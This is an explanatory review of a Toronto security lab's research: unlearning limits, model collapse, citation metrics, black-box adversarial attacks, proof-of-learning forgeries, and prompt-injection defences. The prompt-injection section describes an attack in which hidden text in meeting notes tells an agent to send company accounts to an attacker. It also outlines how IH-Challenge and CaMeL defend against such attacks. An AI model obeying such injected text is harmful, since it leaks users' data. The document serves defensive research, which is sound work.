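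A model can reveal information about a person even if it wasn't trained on their records. For example, if a hospital retrains its model without one patient's data, a user who enters the patient's age, address and other public details may still get a correct guess about the patient's health, because the model learned from similar patients. Shumailov and colleagues had earlier used the term "ununlearning" to describe cases where a prompt restores knowledge a model was supposed to have lost.

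People can also use harmless outputs for harmful purposes, which no change to the model can fully prevent. Removing one set of facts from a model may also alter its answers about others. Bogen and colleagues therefore want courts and policymakers to treat unlearning as a best effort that will sometimes fail.

None of this refutes SISA, which is meant to guarantee only removal. But SISA requires a developer to train the model in shards from the beginning, so it cannot help with an existing model such as Llama 3 405B. Removal may also be the wrong remedy for people who mainly want a chatbot to stop repeating something. The critique's examples show that complete suppression cannot be guaranteed, but they give little evidence of how often a good filter fails, which is what matters for many complaints.

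### How a model collapses

After a doctorate at Cambridge and the postdoc in Toronto, Shumailov became a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when developers train models on text that earlier models wrote. The paper has ties to the lab, since Papernot is a co-author and the affiliations include Toronto and the Vector Institute, as well as Oxford, Cambridge, Imperial College and Edinburgh.

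The paper defines two stages of model collapse. A model first loses information about rare cases. Later, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

The main cause is that every model learns from a finite sample. Suppose a dialect word makes up one in every 1,000 words, and the next model learns from 1,000 words of text. There is a 37 per cent chance that the sample does not contain the word. A model that only reproduces the frequencies it has seen will then never use the word, and no later model can learn it from that model's output. The loss can be greater if the model is too simple for the data or the training procedure fits it badly.

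A normal distribution shows how variety disappears. Suppose a model generates people's heights with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, which is a variance of 100. Draw ten heights from it, calculate their mean and variance, and use those two numbers as the next model. Then draw ten heights from that model, and so on. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, write the change in variance from generation k to the next as

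σ²ₖ₊₁ = σ²ₖ × χ²ₙ₋₁ / (n − 1),

where n is the number of samples and χ²ₙ₋₁ is a random number with an average of n − 1. The variance is therefore multiplied by 1 on average, and it might seem that nothing should shrink. But the multipliers compound. A rise of 50 per cent and a fall of 50 per cent average out to no change, yet together they leave only 75 per cent of the starting value.

With ten samples, the variance in a typical run falls by about 11 per cent per generation. After 20 generations, the variance is about 10 and the standard deviation about 3 cm, so very tall and very short people have almost disappeared. The mean also drifts, because each sample's average is slightly off. Shumailov and colleagues proved that if this continues forever, the variance goes to zero with probability 1.

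Larger samples slow the process. With 1,000 heights per generation, the same loss of variance takes about 2,300 generations instead of 20. Suresh and colleagues found a similar pattern for words. A word that occurs 100 times in the original text has at least a 63 per cent chance of surviving 100 generations.

For the language-model experiment, Shumailov and colleagues further trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. This lowered its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, from 115 to 34. They then gave the model each block of 64 tokens from the articles and had it write the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next generation of the model on that dataset and repeated the process.

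Later generations still learned part of the task but predicted real Wikipedia text less well. When the researchers mixed in a random 10 per cent of the original data at every generation, predictions worsened only slightly. The generated text became more predictable overall but also included more passages that the first model would almost never have written. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model wrote a somewhat confused passage about architecture, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

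### Objections to the collapse prediction

The theorem assumes that each generation learns only from the one before it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that old text stays on the internet when new text is added. They trained small language models on children's stories and had each model write a new set as large as the first. The error rose with every generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones.

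They also proved a version of this for linear regression. If each generation adds a dataset of the same size, the i-th dataset is only 1/i of the total when it is added. Its noise shifts the fitted model by about 1/i as much as it would alone, and adds about 1/i² as much squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the error stays bounded however many generations follow. If the developer replaces the old data each time, every generation adds the same amount of error and the total grows without limit. When the researchers discarded the old data but let the artificial dataset grow to match the size of the accumulated data, performance still declined, though more slowly, so generating more data does not solve the problem by itself.

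Even with accumulation, the error still rose slowly in an experiment with pictures of faces, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) proved that, under certain standard assumptions about the model, models can avoid collapse even as the real share of the accumulated data shrinks towards zero. Without those assumptions, collapse can be arbitrarily fast even when all the original data remains.

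Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), some of whom had also worked on the accumulation study, argue in *Position* that much of the dispute is about how to define model collapse. They found eight definitions in the 28 papers they read, ranging from any increase in error to the complete loss of variety. In one case, an image generator's error doubled over five generations and then levelled off. Its developers called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped rising.

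Schaeffer and colleagues found the same problem within the 2023 preprint of Shumailov's work. The preprint defines collapse as losing rare cases and blurring distinctions, but its theorem about normal distributions shows that the distance from the original data grows without limit. In the example of heights, that growth comes from the drifting mean, not the shrinking variance. In the preprint's language-model experiment, perplexity rose, then fell and settled 12.5 to 50 per cent above the first model's, so the later models were worse but not useless.

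The objection about replaced data convincingly answers predictions of disaster, because developers can keep their old data. The *Nature* paper's test with 10 per cent real data also supports the objection. The loss of rare cases is harder to dismiss, and Schaeffer and colleagues themselves consider it a serious threat. Maini's finding that rewritten web pages make good training data doesn't contradict this concern, because each rewritten page is based on an existing one.

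In the 2025 preprint of *Lost in Retraining*, published in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi studied exponential families, a class of fairly simple statistical models that includes the normal distribution. They found that adding a single real data point in each round of retraining can prevent collapse, however many artificial points there are. With M artificial points, the variance of the random error in each round and the pull of the real point are both proportional to 1/M. Adding artificial data therefore weakens both equally, and the real point continues to matter.

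Preventing collapse in this sense does not keep a model accurate. If the standard deviation of heights stays fixed at 10 cm and each round includes one real height, the model's mean will keep varying around the true mean with a standard deviation of about 7 cm, which is as accurate as an estimate from two real people. King's College London announced in *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) that one data point prevents collapse "in all cases", but according to the preprint, the effect depends on the model and on where the outside data comes from. The researchers have not yet tested it on large neural networks.

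### Two defences against prompt injection

Choquette-Choo and Shumailov have both since worked on prompt injection, in which an AI agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page, email or file. One of Choquette-Choo's projects at OpenAI, *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), trains a model to resist these attacks. He is the fourth of 13 authors on the paper, and the work began well after he left the lab.

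The project teaches the model to rank instructions by source. Instructions from the company that runs the model come first, then the application developer's, the user's, and finally any text that a tool returns. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it doesn't conflict with higher-ranked ones. For example, if the company's instructions forbid revealing a PIN, the model can answer in French at the user's request but cannot reveal the PIN.

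Guo and colleagues built simple tasks of this kind that a short program can grade, for example by checking whether the PIN appears in the answer. During training, a second model writes a conflicting message and revises it based on whether it worked. The first model then learns from these attacks. Since a model could score well by refusing everything that mentions a password, some tasks state that the password is not secret, and a refusal counts as a failure.

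Training GPT-5-Mini this way raised its average score on 16 robustness tests from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. Its score against people who adapted their attacks to the model rose from 63.8 to 88.2 per cent. Those attackers still succeeded about one time in eight, which is too often for an agent that can send money or delete files. The model also became slightly worse at ordinary conversation. Graders preferred its answers to those of o1, an older OpenAI model, 66 per cent of the time, down from 71 per cent before the training.

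Shumailov and colleagues developed CaMeL in 2025, after his time in the lab, while he was at Google DeepMind. It puts the defence outside the model. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise some meeting notes and email the summary to a colleague, and an attacker has added a line to the notes telling the agent to send the company's accounts to another address. An ordinary agent reads the notes before deciding what to do next, so it can end up following the attacker's line. CaMeL turns the user's request into a fixed plan before it reads the notes: open the notes, summarise them, find the colleague's address and send the email. The text of the notes can affect the summary but cannot add a step.

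An attacker might still change the data that the plan uses, for instance by putting a false address for the colleague in the notes. To guard against this, the system labels data by its source and checks each tool call against a set of rules, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes. A rule could allow emails only to addresses from the user's own contacts. Ordinary sandboxing is weaker here because it only limits which tools an agent can use. If the agent is allowed to send email, an injected instruction can still make it send private data in a plausible message.

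The main advantage of these checks over training is that they work even when the model doesn't recognise an attack. However, they need someone to write good rules, and they can't stop an attacker from making the summary itself misleading. The plans are written in a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that a language designed for security would be better, because features such as dynamic typing make it hard to prove where information can flow.

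The separation also makes an agent less useful for some tasks. If a user says "do what my landlord's email asks", the agent can't write the full plan without reading the email, but reading it first would let whoever wrote it control the plan. The agent has to either refuse the task or ask the user to approve the steps.

Shumailov left Google DeepMind in 2025 and now runs AI Sequrity Company, which builds security tools for AI agents. In the announcement of a Cambridge talk that October, *Is it even possible to defend AI agents against attacks in practice?*, Shumailov (2025) said that prompt injection makes agents hard to deploy.

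## What citations and other measures say about the lab's influence

Most citations to Papernot's work are to papers that predate the Toronto lab. The best single source for comparing citation counts is MLSEC's *Influential Security Papers*, a ranking that Konrad Rieck, a professor of computer security in Berlin, ran for seven years. His program used DBLP, a computer science bibliography, to find papers from the leading security conferences, then looked up their citations in Google Scholar. Rieck ended the service in September 2025, after Google began using CAPTCHAs to block automated searches, so the last counts date from mid-2025.

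MLSEC's *Security Papers from the 2010s* and *Security Papers from the 2020s* list the ten most cited papers of each year. The table shows those by Papernot or the former members discussed so far.

| Group | Paper | Citations, mid-2025 | Place in its year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lab | *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* | 5,452 | 2nd of 2016 |
| Before the lab | *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* | 4,725 | 3rd of 2017 |
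| Before the lab | *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations* | 4,206 | 3rd of 2016 |
| Around the move | *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction* | 486 | 10th of 2020 |
| Lab paper | *Machine Unlearning* | 1,187 | 2nd of 2021 |
| Lab paper | *Entangled Watermarks* | 317 | 10th of 2021 |
| Lab paper | *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* | 240 | 6th of 2023 |
| After leaving | *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* | 270 | 3rd of 2024 |

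The three papers from before the lab account for 14,383 of these 16,883 citations, or about 85 per cent, and the lab papers for about 10 per cent. Papernot wrote the extraction paper with co-authors at Google, and it doesn't clearly belong to any group. Choquette-Choo and eight others, not including Papernot, wrote the poisoning paper, which is about planting harmful examples in the web data that developers train on.

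The pre-lab share depends on who is counted. Matthew Jagielski, first author of the extraction paper, later co-wrote two studies on extracting training data from language and image models, which have 2,538 and 780 citations. Including these studies as work from the lab's wider circle would lower the pre-lab share to about 71 per cent. The ranking also covers only security conferences, so it omits the *Nature* paper on model collapse and the original dataset inference paper, but also some of Papernot's early work, such as PATE.

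### Adjusting for age

Older papers have had more time to collect citations. MLSEC therefore also compares each paper with the average for its year:

score = 100 × (citations ÷ average for the year − 1).

The published scores imply an average of about 52 citations for papers from 2021. *Machine Unlearning*, the lab's most cited security paper, has nearly 23 times as many, which gives it a score of 2,179 per cent. *Distillation*, one of the three early papers, has about 24 times the average for 2016, and *Limitations* has about 31 times. *Machine Unlearning* therefore scores almost as high as *Distillation*, although it has far fewer citations.

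In MLSEC's *Top-100 Security Papers*, an all-time list from autumn 2024, *Limitations* was 10th, *Black-Box Attacks* 13th and *Distillation* 16th. The list included no papers from the lab itself. In MLSEC's *Normalized Top-100 Security Papers*, which uses the age-adjusted scores from early 2025, the same three papers were 15th, 17th and 25th, and *Machine Unlearning* was 36th.

The poisoning paper came fourth in the adjusted list with only 195 citations, because the average paper from 2024 had fewer than four. By July it had 270 citations, but its score had fallen by a third because the average for 2024 papers had grown at a faster rate. Scores for very recent papers are therefore unreliable.

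The adjustment also doesn't account for differences between subjects. All ten of the most cited security papers from 2021 concern machine learning, a field with far more researchers than most areas of security. A paper can therefore have far more citations than the average security paper without being unusual among machine-learning papers.

Recent citation growth is more favourable to the lab. The lab's *Machine Unlearning* had 866 citations in December 2024, according to an earlier snapshot of MLSEC's *Security Papers from the 2020s*. It gained 321 in the next seven months, almost as many as the 332 gained by *Limitations*, Papernot's most cited security paper.

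### Why citation databases disagree

Totals for Papernot's whole career vary widely. In April 2026, a profile in the research database Scinapse, *Nicolas Papernot*, listed 150 publications and about 19,000 citations. In March 2026, a second Scinapse profile, also for a Nicolas Papernot at the University of Toronto, listed 66 publications and about 10,300 citations. Scinapse had apparently split his record in two. Even the larger citation total looks low, because Google Scholar showed 14,383 citations to just three of his papers.

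The counts differ partly because Google Scholar includes many preprints and theses that more selective databases leave out. They also depend on whether a database treats two versions of a paper as the same work. DBLP's *Nicolas Papernot* page had at least 229 entries by early 2026, partly because it lists preprints separately from conference and journal versions. The model collapse paper appears there as a 2023 preprint, *The Curse of Recursion*, and as the 2024 *Nature* article under a different title. A database that doesn't link the two versions will split their citations.

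Comparisons within one database avoid some of these problems. In the larger Scinapse profile, papers with Papernot as lead author account for about 65 per cent of the citations. Those papers don't necessarily predate the lab, but professors usually leave lead authorship to their students, so this share fits the pattern in Rieck's ranking.

### The black-box attack of 2017

*Limitations* concerned attackers who know a model's structure and parameters. Earlier researchers had assumed that attackers had either the model's internals or a large set of labelled training data. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues assumed neither in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. Their attacker could only submit inputs and read the labels the model returned, as any customer of an online service can.

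To attack a service that recognises handwritten digits, the attacker collects ten images of each digit and has the service label them. The attacker then trains a substitute model on the 100 answers. The first substitute is poor, so the attacker uses it to choose more images to ask about. For every pixel, the attacker works out whether making it lighter or darker would raise the substitute's confidence in the service's label, then changes the pixel by a fixed amount in that direction. In symbols, an image x with label y becomes

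x′ = x + λ · sign(∂F_y/∂x),

where F_y is the substitute's confidence in y and λ is the size of the step. These changes explore the directions in which the substitute's answer varies most, which helps the attacker find where the service draws the line between one digit and another.

The service labels the new images, and the attacker retrains the substitute on the full collection. Each round doubles the collection, so six rounds turn 100 images into 6,400. Papernot and colleagues also tried querying a model with random noise, but the substitutes learned nothing useful from the answers.

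Adversarial examples that fool the trained substitute model often fool the service's model too, because the two have similar boundaries between labels. In the tests, a model hosted by MetaMind, a deep-learning service, misclassified 84.24 per cent of the adversarial examples. Models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19 and 88.94 per cent, even though the substitutes for them were simple logistic regressions.

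The researchers had created these models through their own accounts, so they had not broken into a product that other people relied on. But each company's system had trained its model automatically, and the researchers could not see inside the trained model, which made the test more realistic than attacking a model they had designed themselves. They reported the attacks to all three companies.

The result made it harder to treat secrecy as a defence. Researchers now had to consider attackers who know only a model's answers, and some soon found attacks that need no substitute model. *Practical Black-Box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks Using Efficient Query Mechanisms* (Bhagoji et al., 2018) estimated the model's gradient directly from its answers and succeeded against classifiers hosted by Clarifai, another commercial service. HopSkipJumpAttack, the fourth most cited security paper of 2020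 in Rieck's ranking, needs only the model's predicted labels.

Papernot won the Steacie Prize, a Canadian science award, in 2025. In a statement for the prize (*Nicolas Papernot*), he gave the black-box result as his first example and wrote that after it, attacks on machine learning "were no longer a hypothetical threat." His second example was the Toronto group's work on how models leak training data when several parties train them together.

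### Proof-of-learning

Citation counts don't show whether later researchers used a paper or refuted it. The most cited paper in Rieck's whole ranking, by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, showed that defensive distillation gives little protection. A paper that cites distillation only as a failed defence still adds one to the 4,206 citations in the table.

Proof-of-learning, one of the lab's own ideas, is a more complicated case. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) sought a way for a developer to prove that it had done the work of training a model. Such a proof could help settle a dispute with someone who had stolen the model and claimed to own it, or let a company check that outside contractors had done the training they were paid for.

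During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights, along with the settings and a record of which examples the model saw in which order. A verifier later loads one set of saved weights, repeats the training up to the next set, and compares the result with what the developer saved. The two never match exactly, because hardware and software introduce small random differences. The verifier therefore accepts the step if

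d(W, W′) < δ,

where W is the saved set of weights, W′ is the verifier's version, d is the distance between them and δ is the tolerance. In the lab's blog post on the scheme, *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021), δ is about a hundredth of the usual distance between two models trained independently on the same data.

Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original training. Jia and colleagues proposed checking only the largest changes to the weights in each pass through the data, because they expected a forged record to contain suspiciously large ones. Suppose a run has ten passes of 1,000 steps each, and the developer saves the weights every 100 steps. A verifier that checks only the largest change in each pass repeats 1,000 steps instead of 10,000.

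A thief has the final weights but not the training steps that led to them. Jia and colleagues argued that reconstructing those steps backwards takes at least as much work as training. They also tried several other ways to forge a training record, and none gave the thief an advantage.

Five months later, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) described a forgery that needed less computation and exploited the verifier's tolerance for error. Suppose the verifier accepts errors of up to 0.1, and the stolen weights are at a distance of 1 from a chosen starting point. The forger divides the straight line from the starting point to the stolen weights into 20 steps of 0.05 and records each point as a saved set of weights. The forger then alters some training examples so that training on them barely changes the model. When the verifier repeats a step, the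 weights hardly move and end up about 0.05 from the next recorded point, so the step passes.

They also proposed altering the data so that a single training step would reach the stolen weights, but they couldn't get this to work. The lab later explained that it probably never would, because a small colour image contains only 3,072 numbers, while one update to the network changes about 270,000.

On the lab's blog in May 2022, Fang and colleagues conceded that a fixed tolerance and selective checking could allow forgery, but they disputed how Zhang and colleagues had tested their attack. Zhang and colleagues had saved the weights only every 100 steps, which requires a larger tolerance. The verifier is supposed to choose that interval, and the attack failed on CIFAR-100 when the interval was ten steps. Zhang and colleagues also reported errors for honest records that were about ten times smaller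 than the lab's own, which suggested that the forger and the verifier had used the same machine.

The post called the problems "easily addressed" if developers withheld the training data and released only a hash, a short code that lets others check the data without seeing them. Three months later, the lab published evidence against this in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which Congyu Fang wrote with all seven researchers behind the original scheme. The paper described forgeries that worked under different settings, took a fraction of the computation the earlier attack needed and did not require the original training data, so withholding the data would not stop them. A forger could also exploit the rule about checking the largest changes by steering the verifier towards steps that would pass.

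Fang and colleagues also explained why the scheme is hard to repair. To set the right tolerance, a verifier needs to know how random noise affects training, and no one has a precise enough model of this. To prove that forgery must take a lot of computation, researchers would have to show that knowing the final weights doesn't make it easier to construct a plausible training path, which depends on open problems in learning theory. Fang and colleagues suggested that developers might commit to their dataset in advance, so that a forger couldn't invent one afterwards.

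The attack paper and the lab's critical paper both cite the 2021 paper and report that its method is insecure. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) also cites it, and uses the training log to help answer membership-inference claims. A citation database counts all three papers in the same way.

### Conferences, appointments and public attention

Papernot also influences the field by organising conferences. He helped to found the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), according to University of Toronto's *Nicolas Papernot*, and co-chaired it in 2023 and 2024. The conference gives researchers a dedicated venue for work they would otherwise send to general security or machine-learning conferences. DBLP lists three papers co-written by Papernot at the 2025 edition, including the one on verifiable unlearning with Eisenhofer and Chandrasekaran. These papers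 are weak evidence of the conference's importance because one of its founders co-wrote them. The number of submissions from unconnected groups would be a better measure.

Papernot is programme co-chair of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy for 2026 and 2027, according to his homepage, *Nicolas Papernot*. Programme chairs oversee the selection of papers, and this symposium covers all of computer security, so the appointment is good evidence that security researchers outside his speciality trust his judgement.

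The lab's recent work has also attracted public attention. In June 2026, the group demonstrated a computer worm that uses freely available AI models to adapt as it spreads. In September, the University of Toronto's *U of T researcher calls for independent testing of powerful AI models* described the coverage as "global headlines", though the university's news service has an interest in promoting its researchers.

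In the interview, Papernot called for universities to investigate powerful models for cybersecurity threats before companies release them. He also said that AI mainly exposes how weak existing security is, because it makes attacks cheaper. In his view, investing in basic measures such as stronger authentication would be easier than hoping for an AI system that fixes everything. He was due to discuss the risks to critical infrastructure and national security at a public event in Toronto that day. The interview shows that Papernot has a public platform, but it includes no example of a government or company changing its policy because of the lab's work.
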